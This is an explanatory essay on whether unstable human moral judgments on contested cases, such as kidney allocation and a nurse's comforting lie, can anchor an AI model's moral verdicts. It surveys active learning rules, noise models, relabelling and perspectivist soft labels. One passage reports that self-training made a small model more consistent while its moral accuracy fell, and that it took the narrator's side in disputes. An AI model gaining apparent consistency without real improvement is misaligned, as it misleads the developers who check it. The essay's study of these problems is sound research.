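# Whether unstable human judgments on contested moral cases can anchor an AI model

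## How contested moral cases are chosen for fresh human judgment

Developers who want an AI model to make moral judgments usually train and test it on judgments from people. A person, called a rater or annotator, reads a short description of a case and records an answer, such as that a lie was permissible or that one patient should get a kidney ahead of another. This answer is called a moral label. Because collecting labels takes time and money, developers often let an algorithm choose which cases people judge next, a method called active learning. On moral questions, the algorithm tends to pick cases that divide people, and on which the same person may give a different answer a week later. Researchers disagree about what such answers are worth and whether they can anchor a model's moral judgments.

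### Two patients and one kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed online participants pairs of fictional patients and asked which of the two should receive the only available kidney. In one pair, Patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, had one elderly dependent, had waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited 3 years, could work 40 hours a week and was obese. Participants chose Patient A in 52.9% of their answers. This case is contested because neither answer had a large majority, for which Boerstler and colleagues set the threshold at 75% agreement. In another pair, Patient A was ahead on years gained, dependents, waiting time and weight, while Patient B's only advantage was being able to work ten more hours a week, and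 participants chose Patient A in 99.2% of their answers.

To predict such choices, the same researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choices between pairs. It takes the difference between the two patients on each feature, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

log-odds of choosing A = sum over features of weight × (A's value − B's value)

The person will almost certainly choose patient A if the total is large and positive, and patient B if it is large and negative. When the total is zero, each patient has a 50% chance of being chosen, and the pairs with that total form the model's decision boundary. A neural network's calculation is more complicated, but it also has a decision boundary.

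### Why a model that revises itself needs an anchor

A model that has learned from labels like these might then revise its verdicts without further human input. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly instructed language models to correct their moral answers, without hinting at what might be wrong. Performance levelled off over successive rounds, which Liu and colleagues count in the method's favour, but a model's answers can stabilise and still be wrong.

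De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, give evidence that a model can become more consistent without getting better at moral judgment. They trained a small language model at Google DeepMind on dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model produced eight competing arguments and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded the arguments that won. On a separate set of ambiguous moral scenarios, swapping the order of the two options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs before training and 6.6% after, so a developer who checked only for consistency would have recorded an improvement. But accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and the rate at which the model took the narrator's side in everyday disputes, whichever party was narrating, barely changed (45.3% before, 44.0% after). Fables are a crude measure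 of moral judgment and the model was small, though the same divergence appeared in all three training runs.

Developers therefore need an anchor, a set of human judgments that they correct the model towards and that does not depend on the model. Engineers use similar anchors outside ethics. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lists keeping real data in the training loop as one known remedy for drift in models that train on their own output. The system in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) mixes a fixed reference into every update of its reward model, the component that scores the system's behaviour. The paper's software-engineering runs had no held-out human preferences, so the reference was a vector of zeros. This kept the system close to neutrality, but not necessarily close to what people want.

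Raters who have picked up their views from the model are a poor check on it, and it is also hard to ensure that raters are independent. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* models a loop in which a system's outputs shape users' preferences, and those preferences then determine which outputs are used in the next round of training.

People cannot supply fresh judgments for every case, although doing so would solve part of this problem. The five patient features in the larger of the two kidney studies yield 5,760,000 possible comparisons. Participants averaged 8.5 seconds on the comparisons that the researchers repeated, and at that pace one person would need about 13,600 hours to answer every possible comparison once.

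According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026), the dominant way to combine models with people in labelling work generally is to have a language model label everything and send people only the items on which its confidence is low. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a production video-moderation system that works along these lines. For value-sensitive questions, OpenAI went directly to about 1,000 people in 19 countries in 2025, but they too reviewed prompts and responses that the company had selected beforehand.

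### Three selection rules

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) describes active selection as a loop. Developers train a model on the labels they have, a formula ranks the remaining cases by how useful a label would be, and people label the top-ranked cases. The loop repeats until the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough. The selection rules below differ only in the ranking formula. Their inventors designed them for unlabelled cases, but the same formulas can also rank labelled cases for relabelling.

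**Uncertainty sampling** ranks cases by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. If the model gives Patient A a probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂ (1−p)

This is 0 when p is 0 or 1, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, 0.97 when p is 0.6, and 1 when p is 0.5. With two possible answers, the rule therefore picks the cases with p closest to 0.5, which in a linear model are the cases with totals closest to zero. It takes little compute, since one pass of one model over the pool is enough. Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed language-technology practitioners for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* and found it was the most common rule in 33 recent projects with human annotators.

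The weakness of choosing cases by the model's uncertainty is that a probability of 50% can mean either that the model has too little information about the case or that it has correctly learned that people are evenly split. Gruber and colleagues point out that the classic active learning loop assumes that each case has one true label and that the labeller supplies it without error. Under those assumptions, high entropy can only come from too little information, but without them it may come from the case itself, and no number of further labels will remove it.

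**Bayesian selection by mutual information** separates the two meanings. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, called their version BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. (The disagreement in the name is between candidate models, not between people.) In place of a single model, the algorithm keeps a range of candidates that all fit the labels so far, each with a probability of being right. For every case it averages the candidates' predictions and takes the entropy of that average. Then it takes the entropy of each candidate's own prediction, averages those, and subtracts:

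mutual information = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

If two equally likely candidates both put the chance of the answer "Patient A" at 50%, the average is 50% and its entropy is 1 bit. Each candidate's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0, and a new label would not help distinguish the candidates. If one candidate instead puts the chance at 95% and the other at 5%, the average is still 50% and its entropy is still 1 bit, so uncertainty sampling ranks the two cases equally. But each candidate's own entropy is now only about 0.29 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.71 bits. A single answer of "Patient A" would shift the odds between the candidates from even to 19 to 1 in favor of the first.

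Houlsby and colleagues note that selection by entropy alone can query the same noisy regions repeatedly, and they designed BALD to avoid this. They also extended BALD to choices between pairs, where the probability of an answer depends on the difference between two underlying scores, as in the kidney model.

The method needs candidates that really differ. The video-moderation team considered letting several models vote on each item but decided against it, because a second or third model often returned the same label as the first. When candidates are that similar, mutual information is close to zero on every case, including those they all get wrong.

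**Selection by change** compares a model with its own earlier version. *Semi-Supervised Active Learning with Temporal Output Discrepancy* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that runs the current model and the previous round's model on every case in the pool, then sends people the cases where the two outputs differ most. Applied to moral verdicts, it would rank a case that moves from 95% for Patient A to 40% above one that moves from 55% to 45%. Uncertainty sampling on the current model would reverse that order, because 45% is closer to 50%.

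The argument for the rule is that training changes a model's output most where its error is large. Huang and colleagues prove that, if training steps are small and the model's gradients stay bounded, the change in the output for a case over a stretch of training is at most a constant times the square root of the loss (the measured error) accumulated on that case. A large change is therefore evidence of a large error, but a small change doesn't show that the error was small. Their experiments used images, which have correct labels. When a model revises its moral verdicts by its own standards, the "error" is the distance from the revision's target, and that target may itself be wrong. A large change is therefore a good reason to ask people about a case, but it isn't evidence that the new verdict is better than the old one.

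### Why selection finds unsettled answers

Let d be the strength of a person's preference for Patient A over Patient B, negative if the person leans towards B, and let s measure how much chance enters into the answer. A common model of choice gives the probability of answering "A" as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s))

This is the kidney formula again, with d/s as the log-odds. If the person answers the same question twice, far enough apart that the answers are independent, they can differ in two ways, A then B or B then A. Each has probability P(1−P), so the chance of a reversal is 2P(1−P). That chance is highest at d = 0, where it is one half. It falls to 39% when d equals s, 21% when d is twice s, and under 4% when d is four times s.

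The kidney data roughly fit this. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's feature weights, used them to calculate how far apart the two patients in a pair were for that participant, and compared this gap with how consistently the participant chose the same patient. On contested pairs, participants tended to change their answers more often when the gap was smaller, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between gap and consistency. This result is partly circular because the weights were estimated from the same answers, so changing answers on a repeated pair pulls the estimated gap towards zero.

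The formula also assumes that randomness enters after the person has weighed up the patients. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) calls this response noise and distinguishes it from preference noise, where the person's weights vary each time they are asked. Under preference noise, the total varies more when the patients differ more. A person can then reverse their choice between two patients who differ greatly on several features, even if they clearly favour one on average.

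If P is the probability that a person answers yes to a case, then 2P(1−P) is the probability that two independent answers from that person differ. Both this probability and entropy peak at P = ½ and fall on either side. So if a model predicts a person's answers well, uncertainty sampling selects the cases on which that person is most likely to reverse.

Selecting cases by mutual information (BALD) also favours those that people find close, though less strongly than uncertainty sampling does. Two candidate models can strongly favour different patients only if the case contains a trade-off that they resolve differently, such as years of life against years of waiting. They will not disagree this way about a pair in which Patient A leads on nearly everything. People also tend to find cases with trade-offs close. As labels accumulate and the remaining candidates converge on 50% for such a case,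 BALD stops selecting it, whereas uncertainty sampling continues to do so.

Which cases selection by change picks depends on the size of the revision. In a linear model, x is the list of differences between the patients, w is the list of weights, and the verdict is A when the total w·x is positive. A revision adds δ to the weights, so the total becomes w·x + δ·x. The verdict flips only if δ·x has the opposite sign to w·x and is larger in size. Since the size of δ·x cannot exceed the length of δ times the length of x, a small revision can flip only cases whose original total was small relative to how much the patients differ.

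In an invented example, a model for allocating a kidney gives a weight of 0.10 to each year of life gained and 0.20 to each year of waiting. In a close case, Patient A would gain 10 fewer years than Patient B but has waited 4 years longer. A's score minus B's is −1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2, so B gets the kidney. In a settled case, A would gain 20 more years than B but has waited 2 years less, so the difference is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 and A gets the kidney. Raising the weight on waiting to 0.26 changes the difference in the close case to +0.04, so A gets the kidney instead of B. The difference in the settled case falls to 1.48, which still favors A. A larger revision, which cuts the weight on years gained to 0.02 and raises the weight on waiting to 0.30, changes the settled case's difference to −0.2 and reverses that decision too.

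After a small revision, the model's verdicts flip on cases near its boundary, and fresh labels on those cases will tend to be unstable. A large revision also flips verdicts on cases like the second, where people may be nearly unanimous. Labels on those cases are far more informative, because they can show that the revision went wrong.

Cases near the model's decision boundary are near people's own boundary only to the extent that the model's judgments track theirs. There is some evidence that capable models' judgments do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models agree with human coders more where the coders agree with one another, and less where they do not. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured something similar by asking two models which of two arguments was better, then swapping the order. The larger model changed its choice in 16.6%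 of pairs that people had rated about equal, but in only 2.6% of pairs with a clear human favourite. The smaller model changed its choice in 35.1% and 22.7% of these pairs, respectively. Its changes are a poor guide to which cases people find close, and a selection rule based on them would send raters many easy cases. The raters' labels for those cases would at least be steady, and where they contradicted the model they would reveal the model's plain errors.

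### Disagreement, instability and systematic shift

Raters can split on a case for several reasons. Disagreement means that different people answer the same case differently. Instability means that one person answers it differently on different occasions, though nothing relevant has changed. A systematic shift means that something irrelevant, such as the order of the options, moves answers in a consistent direction. The table shows invented answers from four raters who judge the same pair of kidney patients twice. In the last row, the second time the question is asked, it lists Patient B first.

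| Pattern | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, no instability | A, A | A, A | B, B | B, B | 50%, then 50% |
| Instability | A, B | A, B | B, A | B, A | 50%, then 50% |
| Systematic shift | A, B | A, B | A, A | B, B | 75%, then 25% |

The top two rows are identical the first time the question is asked. A survey that asks each question only once, as most do, therefore can't distinguish four people with firm, opposed views from four people with no firm view. Under the choice model, if every rater has the same P, two raters will disagree with probability 2P(1−P), which is also the probability that one rater will give different answers when asked twice. Only disagreement above that rate is a sign that the raters hold different views. The last row would mislead a developer in another way, because a survey that always listed the patients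 in the same order would show a clear majority whose direction depended on that order.

How a developer should handle labels on contested cases depends on which of these patterns lies behind them, and there are three competing views. The first is that each rater has a stable preference that single answers record with some error, so averaging enough answers removes the error. The second, called perspectivism, is that the differences between raters are information, and a model should learn the proportions in which people give each answer. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* and treat preserving that variety as valuable in itself. The third is that a person who keeps changing answers may have no settled judgment for a label to record, and a model corrected towards such labels has no anchor.

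## The view that instability is noise and can be averaged out

On the noise view, a rater who gives a kidney to Patient A on Monday and to Patient B on Thursday may prefer Patient A on both days. The second answer would then be a mistake, made because the rater skimmed a line, lost concentration or lost track while weighing five features at once. Asking the same question enough times would show which answer was the mistake.

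### A true preference and a rate of error

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) state this view statistically in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. Conjoint surveys resemble the kidney studies. Respondents choose between two political candidates, immigrants or housing developments whose attributes the researchers assign at random. Clayton and colleagues reran eight published surveys and repeated the first question at the end, with the left and right options swapped. Respondents chose the same option 77% of the time on average, with individual surveys ranging from 73.0% to 80.7%. None of the 9,472 people in the project's surveys reported noticing a repeated question.

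In their model, each respondent truly prefers one option but reports the other with some probability τ below one half. Two independent answers from the same respondent then differ with probability 2τ(1 − τ), as with the reversals in the previous section.

If 75% of repeated answers match, τ is about 0.15, which means that about 15% of recorded choices are the opposite of what the respondent prefers. Adding respondents doesn't remove this error from the group's result. When there are only two answers, more people slip out of the larger camp than out of the smaller one, and the recorded share moves towards 50%. But the distortion is predictable, so a researcher who knows τ can undo it:

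true share = (recorded share − τ) / (1 − 2τ)

If τ is 0.15, a recorded majority of 70% corresponds to a true majority of about 79%, and the 52.9% for Patient A in the contested kidney pair to 54.1%.

Clayton and colleagues also have evidence that many people who reverse themselves do have views. In another survey, they asked respondents to choose between candidates and also asked them directly about parties and policies, then repeated all the questions about a week later. Answers to the direct questions matched 86.7% to 97.4% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the choices between candidates, so weighing trade-offs between candidates seems to cause much of the inconsistency. The match rate for candidate choices after a week was also no lower than the rates for questions repeated within minutes. If people had been changing their minds, there should have been more reversals after a week, though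 the comparison is loose because the surveys differed.

### What inconsistency reveals about strength

Economists often go further and treat a person's inconsistency as a measurement of how much they care. They use random utility models, in which a person attaches a value to each option, adds a random amount to each on every occasion, and picks the higher total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the result is the choice formula from the previous section, and with weighted features it is the Bradley–Terry model. Turned round, the formula gives the strength of a preference from the frequency of a choice:

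d/s = ln(P / (1 − P))

Someone who chooses Patient A 86% of the time has a preference of strength 1.82, measured in units of that person's own noise. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time has a preference of strength 0.41, less than a quarter as large. If someone always chooses A, we can tell that the preference is large compared with the noise, but we can't put a finite number on it.

On this view, contested cases are useful because they show how much weight a rater gives one consideration relative to another. Suppose one patient would gain ten more years of life and the other has waited five years longer. If the rater picks each patient half the time, one year of waiting is worth two years of life to that rater. Even a thousand unanimous answers about pairs in which one patient has a much stronger claim would leave that ratio almost unknown.

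The two models differ on how often people err on close cases. The correction by Clayton and colleagues assumes one error rate for a whole survey. They defend this with experiments in which reliability did not rise as the two options became more different, except in extreme and unrealistic pairs. In a random utility model, the error rate approaches 50% as the options become closer in value, and the kidney data fit that pattern better. The results may conflict because Clayton and colleagues compared pairs across all their respondents, while Boerstler and colleagues estimated closeness for each participant separately. A pair that is close for one person can be clear-cut for another. Errors also seem to depend on the case in image labelling, where Shafir, Hacohen and Weinshall (2025) argue in *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* that annotators mislabel hard examples more often and that hard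 examples cluster together. If the same is true of moral cases, active selection gives raters the cases where each answer reveals least about which side they favour.

### How much repetition buys

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out how accurate a majority vote is when each label is right with probability p and the errors are independent. For three labels, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

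p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a rater gives their dominant answer 86% of the time, this comes to 0.636 + 0.311, or about 95%. (Two answers from that rater would match about 76% of the time, close to the average in the rerun surveys.) The same calculation gives the other entries below.

| Chance of the dominant answer | One asking | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 95% | 98% |
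| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If a person gives their dominant answer 86% of the time, asking them twice more and taking the majority removes most of the error. At 55%, a developer would have to ask the same person the same question about a kidney roughly 270 times for the majority to match the dominant answer 95% of the time, and nobody will answer that many times. At 50%, the person has no dominant answer.

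The arithmetic for a group is similar. The standard error of a share near one half is about 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of raters, so distinguishing a share from an even split at two standard errors takes

n = (2 × 0.5 / distance from 50%)²

The test requires 16 raters for a 75% majority and about 1,190 for the 52.9% majority in the contested kidney pair. Even with 1,190 raters, a true majority of 52.9% would pass only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,400 raters. The correction for τ doesn't help, because it increases the sampling error by the same factor as the majority. Kidney participants averaged 8.5 seconds per answer, so 1,190 answers take under three hours of human time. That is manageable for one case, but a thousand such cases would take about 2,800 hours.

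### Algorithms that decide when to ask again

A developer with a fixed budget must choose between a second label on an old case and a first label on a new one. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) argues that models often learn more from many cases labelled once each than from fewer cases labelled repeatedly. *Re-Active Learning*, by the same researchers (2016), uses an algorithm to make this choice. It first shows that uncertainty sampling fails if it can pick cases that already have labels, because the new label agrees with the old ones, the model doesn't change, and the algorithm sends out the same case again, indefinitely.

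Their replacement, impact sampling, trains the model twice for each candidate case, once as if the next label were "yes" and once as if it were "no". It then measures how many of the model's predictions would change. When a case already has many labels, another one rarely changes the majority, so the case's impact shrinks and the algorithm selects others. In most of their experiments, Lin and colleagues flipped each true label independently with probability 0.25. With real labels from volunteers and paid workers, impact sampling did significantly better than the alternatives at recognising statements about where a person was born, but not at classifying galaxies.

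How fast the impact shrinks depends heavily on that 0.25. After 100 labels, the chance that the vote is exactly tied, so that the next label decides it, is about one in 22 million if each label is right 75% of the time. If each label is a coin toss, the chance is 8%. The algorithm would therefore keep returning to an evenly split moral case long after the answers had shown the split.

*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) deals with this more directly. Its method uses the model's prediction and the raters' votes to score how likely each case's current consensus label is to be correct, then collects more labels where the score is low. An added term lowers the score for cases with few labels, so a case with one doubtful label ranks higher for relabeling than a case on which many raters have already split. Contrary to the 2014 finding, Goh and Mueller report that the option to relabel almost never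 hurt and appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong.

ActiveLab treats the consensus as the best guess at a true answer and weights each rater by how often they agree with the others. If always giving the overall most common answer would match the consensus half the time, a rater who agrees with the others on 80% of shared cases gets a weight of 0.6, and one who agrees on 60% gets 0.2. The second rater is probably careless if the task is labeling images of cats and trucks, but on kidney allocation they may hold a firm minority view, which the method would give a third of the first rater's weight.

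Another response to noise is to rely less on contested cases. Vembu and Zilles (2016), in *Interactive Learning from Multiple Noisy Labels*, treat disagreement as a sign that a case lies near the decision boundary and give that case less influence on training. This protects the model from bad labels, but it works poorly with active selection, because the developer would spend the labelling budget on contested cases and then discount the results.

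### Whether one rater can stand in for several

All this arithmetic needs errors that are independent from one answer to the next. Forhad and Shi (2026), in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, rely on it heavily, because their method reserves part of the budget for going back to the same annotator. They defend this with an argument about averages. Suppose a developer picks at random between two annotators with error rates α₁ and α₂, using probabilities p₁ and p₂. The expected error of a single label is

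α = p₁α₁ + p₂α₂

which is also the error of one annotator with rate α. Forhad and Shi conclude that asking one expert repeatedly can stand in for asking several, a useful result in fields where experts are scarce.

The equation holds for one label, but the benefit of relabelling depends on how several labels vary together. Suppose five raters each err on 20% of cases, independently. Their majority answer is wrong on about 6% of cases. Now suppose one rater is wrong on 20% of cases because of a fixed misunderstanding. Each of that rater's answers is as accurate as one from the first group, but asking the same rater five times and taking the majority answer still gives an error rate of 20%.

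Forhad and Shi's formula also underestimates the chance of error, even when errors are independent. It uses a Poisson distribution, a standard model of rare events, which puts the chance of three wrong labels at 0.3% when the annotator errs 30% of the time. Three independent labels would all be wrong 2.7% of the time, and at least two would be wrong 21.6% of the time.

Their method works in their own tests. With 30% of labels wrong, it reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 88% when the algorithm chose cases for relabelling at random. But they produced the errors by flipping correct labels at random, so the simulated annotator had no convictions that would lead it to repeat an error. They acknowledge that people's errors may be correlated.

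van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, measured that correlation in people. In three yearly competitions, a Dutch casino chain asked visitors to guess how many objects were in a large transparent container, and many visitors guessed more than once. The researchers split each guess into parts:

error = bias shared by everyone + the person's own bias + random noise

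Averaging one person's guesses removes only random noise, while averaging across people also removes personal biases. In these data the personal biases varied about twice as much as the noise, so averaging any number of guesses from one person was barely better than averaging two guesses from different people. Waiting between guesses helped, lowering the correlation between a person's first two guesses from above 0.8 when they made both at once to about 0.5 when several weeks had passed. Full independence is possible in principle. Herzog (2014) describes an experiment by the psychologist Stroop in which one participant's repeated rankings had errors as independent as those of different participants, but calls this an ideal condition.

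The casino knew how many objects were in the container, so a personal bias was a mistake. With moral labels, a rater's lean towards patients with dependents is part of the view that the label should record. Asking that rater again after a long enough gap helps a developer learn the rater's view, but it is a poor way to learn what a population thinks. A developer could collect 1,190 answers on the contested kidney pair by asking 238 people five times each, but if those people hold firm views, the estimate of the population's view is no more precise than one from 238 single answers.

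### Whether the errors centre on the person's view

Even if a rater's errors are independent, the majority answer can be wrong when the errors are skewed. Suppose a rater feels that Patient A is ahead by 1 point on six occasions out of ten, but on the other four thinks of Patient B's children and puts B ahead by 3. The rater chooses A 60% of the time, so a majority of many askings will favour A. Yet the rater's average feeling is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which favours B. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) point out in *Time Will Tell* that nobody can infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about the distribution of the noise. They propose using response times to address this, since people tend to decide faster when one option is further ahead. In this example, the rater would choose B faster than A.

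Whether noise averages out also depends on where it enters. The lecture handout *Noisy Cognition and Economic Decision Making* (2022) describes the usual models as ones in which a person computes the value of each option accurately and noise enters only when they compare the options. In the alternative it sets out, noise corrupts the features before the person values the options. Errors in the features may not cancel. If each further year of waiting counts for a little less than the one before, a rater who overestimates a wait by two years as often as they underestimate it by two years will, on average, give it too little weight.

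The most serious problem for a developer is an error that all raters share, because adding raters or repeating the question won't reduce it. In the casino's 2015 competition, the typical guess (the geometric mean) across 407,622 entries was 86% too high. Answers to moral questions can't be checked against a physical count, but something similar happens when wording moves everyone's answers in the same direction.

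In an invented case, a nurse tells the family of a patient who died in pain that he did not suffer. Suppose 56% of people would say yes if asked whether it was permissible for the nurse "to spare the family", and 46% would if asked whether it was permissible "to lie to the family". At least one person in ten would then answer yes to the first wording and no to the second. If the developer wants the average over both wordings, 51%, but uses only the first, 100 raters would give an estimate of 56%, give or take 10 points, a range that includes 51%. With 10,000 raters, the estimate would be 56%, give or take 1 point, which excludes 51%. Adding raters narrows the range but does not remove the 5-point error from using only one wording.

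Defenders of the noise view have a good reply. The survey can turn the systematic shift into noise by randomly assigning each rater a wording and an order of options. The shifts then become part of the variation between answers, and the average comes out at 51%. This works well for the order of the options, because there are only two orders, neither has any bearing on who should get a kidney, and weighting them equally favours neither.

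There is no such fixed set of wordings. A third version, asking whether it was permissible "to deceive a grieving family", might get 40% yes, and the average over the three would be 47%, turning a narrow majority for yes into a narrow majority for no. Even with the original two, yes has a majority only if the first wording gets more than 40% of the weight. A developer could exclude "lie" as loaded, or exclude "spare the family" because it hides that the nurse said something false. To choose between them, the developer has to decide whether the falsehood is what matters about the case, which is the question the raters were being asked.

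## The view that a model should learn the spread of judgments

When 60% of raters say the nurse acted permissibly and 40% disagree, a majority vote gives the model one label, "permissible", and discards the minority judgments. Perspectivists want the model to learn the 60/40 split. The anchor for that case is then a proportion, which gives the model a definite target even though the case is contested.

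Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile set out this position in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021). In the weak form they describe, researchers collect labels from as many raters as they can but may still combine them into one answer per case. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a paper on predicting how different audiences react to political images, contrasts the weak and strong forms as researchers now use them. Weak perspectivists assume that a correct answer exists and that some raters come closer to it than others, so they weight raters by reliability, much as ActiveLab does. Strong perspectivists, the only ones whose position really competes with the noise view, hold that several valid answers can coexist, and they train the model to predict the whole distribution or each group's answer.

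Differences between people's labels for the same item are usually called human label variation, a term Plank (2022) introduced in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. Plank argued that researchers usually try to minimise this variation because they assume a single true label, and so neglect differences that come from genuine disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible answers. Gruber and colleagues use the term only for plausible differences, not errors. Under that definition, human label variation can't be measured directly from a set of labels, because the labels also contain errors.

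### What a majority label erases

Suppose 60% of raters always put dependents ahead of waiting time when allocating a kidney, and the other 40% always do the opposite. Whenever the two conflict, the majority label favours the patient with dependents. A model trained on those labels will favour that patient every time, as it would if 95% of raters had put dependents first.

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, trace the habit of discarding minority answers partly to a confusion between two meanings of "bias". A rater whose answers lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense but not necessarily prejudiced, and may know more than the others, as someone who has spent years on dialysis might know more about waiting for a kidney. The paper also cites evidence that combined labels agree disproportionately with white raters. Recruiting more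 diverse raters doesn't solve this if a majority vote then removes what the smaller groups added.

### A target estimated from ten raters

Suppose a developer asks ten people whether the nurse acted permissibly, and six say yes. The estimated proportion is 6/10, or 60%, and its standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.15

If six of ten randomly chosen raters say the nurse acted permissibly, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of the population who think so runs from 31% to 83%. Even if that share were only 40%, ten such raters would give six or more yes answers about one time in six. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points either way takes about 380 raters.

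A soft label of 0.6 hides this uncertainty, since six yes answers out of ten and 600 out of 1,000 produce the same number. Gruber and colleagues describe using a distribution over the possible proportions as the label instead, which would preserve the uncertainty by being wide for ten raters and narrow for 1,000. They note that researchers have studied this kind of label least.

To train on soft labels, developers usually minimise cross-entropy. If q is the share of raters who said yes and p is the model's probability of yes, the loss on the case is

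loss = −q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − p)

Setting the slope to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only when p = q. Training therefore pulls the model towards 60% on this case. With the majority label, q is 1 and the loss keeps falling until the model is certain. The developer could also train on the ten answers one at a time, as six yes labels and four no labels. The total loss would be exactly ten times the soft-label loss, so the two methods favour the same prediction. For the same reason, the developer doesn't need 380 raters on every training case. Ten-rater proportions are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors partly cancel if the model learns from thousands of similar cases.

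Cross-entropy works less well as a score, because a perfect prediction doesn't score zero. Jensen–Shannon divergence fixes this. It takes the average of the raters' distribution and the model's distribution, and compares their entropies:

divergence = entropy of the average − average of the two entropies

This is the BALD formula from earlier, with the raters and the model in place of two candidate models. When 60% of raters say yes, the two scores are as follows.

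| Model's probability of yes | Cross-entropy (bits) | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.971 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| 90% | 1.420 | 0.091 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.236 |

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement. Because cross-entropy had behaved counterintuitively as a score, the organisers replaced it with simpler distances, including the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and human distributions of judgments.

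Human answers contain sampling error whichever score is used. If the true proportion is 60% and each case is judged by a random sample of ten raters, a model that predicts 60% would have an average divergence of about 0.02 bits, and one that always predicts 50% would have about 0.03. That gap is easy to detect over thousands of cases, but sampling error could easily hide it in a few dozen contested cases chosen for relabelling.

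### Models of raters and groups

A developer can predict how each rater would answer and count the predictions, rather than predict the proportion directly. One common design has a shared network that reads the case and a separate output layer for each rater. This takes a lot of computation when there are many raters, and some raters provide very little data to learn from. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) mentions an emotion dataset in which individual raters labelled between 3 and 4,800 examples.

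Belay and colleagues' algorithm measures how often each pair of raters agrees on the cases they share, clusters raters who tend to agree, and takes a majority vote within each cluster. It needs no information about raters' age, politics or background. They report better classification across 40 datasets than with either a single majority label or a model of each rater. But they score the final predictions against the overall majority label, which doesn't directly reward a model for learning a minority cluster's judgments. Fleisig and colleagues found that this mismatch between method and scoring was common in perspectivist work.

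Another method needs no separate output layers. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) showed a language model examples of a rater's past answers and asked it to predict that rater's next one. Adding up these predictions gave competitive soft labels. The top three systems in the LeWiDi competition all built their distributions from predictions of individual raters.

### What active selection has to change

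Gruber and colleagues conclude that entropy alone is unsuitable for choosing cases when people really disagree, because high entropy can come from that disagreement as well as from the model's ignorance.

An alternative from Baumler and colleagues trains a second model to predict how divided the raters will be, then picks the cases where the predicted entropy differs most from the first model's own. If both entropies are 0.97 bits, as for a 60/40 split, the case has low priority. If the first model is at 50% but the second predicts a 95/5 split, the gap is about 0.71 bits and the algorithm sends the case to human raters. The comparison can miss cases where the first model favors the minority answer, because a model that gives "yes" a 60% probability has the same entropy as a population in which 60% say no.

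The rest of the active learning loop has to change as well. Gruber and colleagues argue that training and evaluation need measures that compare distributions, and that the algorithm must be able to request several labels for the same case. It also has to choose who answers, since a label from a member of a minority may add information that a tenth label from the majority does not. Ordinary active learning assumes that every label takes the same effort, which is doubtful if contested cases take longer to think about.

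Finally, the developer has to separate real variation from error. Gruber and colleagues point out that researchers reason in a circle here, taking disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then using that supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is real. Most of the surveyed work avoids the problem by treating all variation as error or all of it as real.

### Firm people and wavering people

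Two large populations could each give 60% yes answers on the nurse case in different ways. In the first, 60% of people always say yes and 40% always say no. In the second, every person wavers and says yes with probability 0.6 each time. As with the four kidney raters, a developer who asks each person only once can't distinguish the two. If the developer draws ten people, the chance of getting exactly six yes answers is about 25% for either population. Drawing a million people wouldn't help if each still answered only once.

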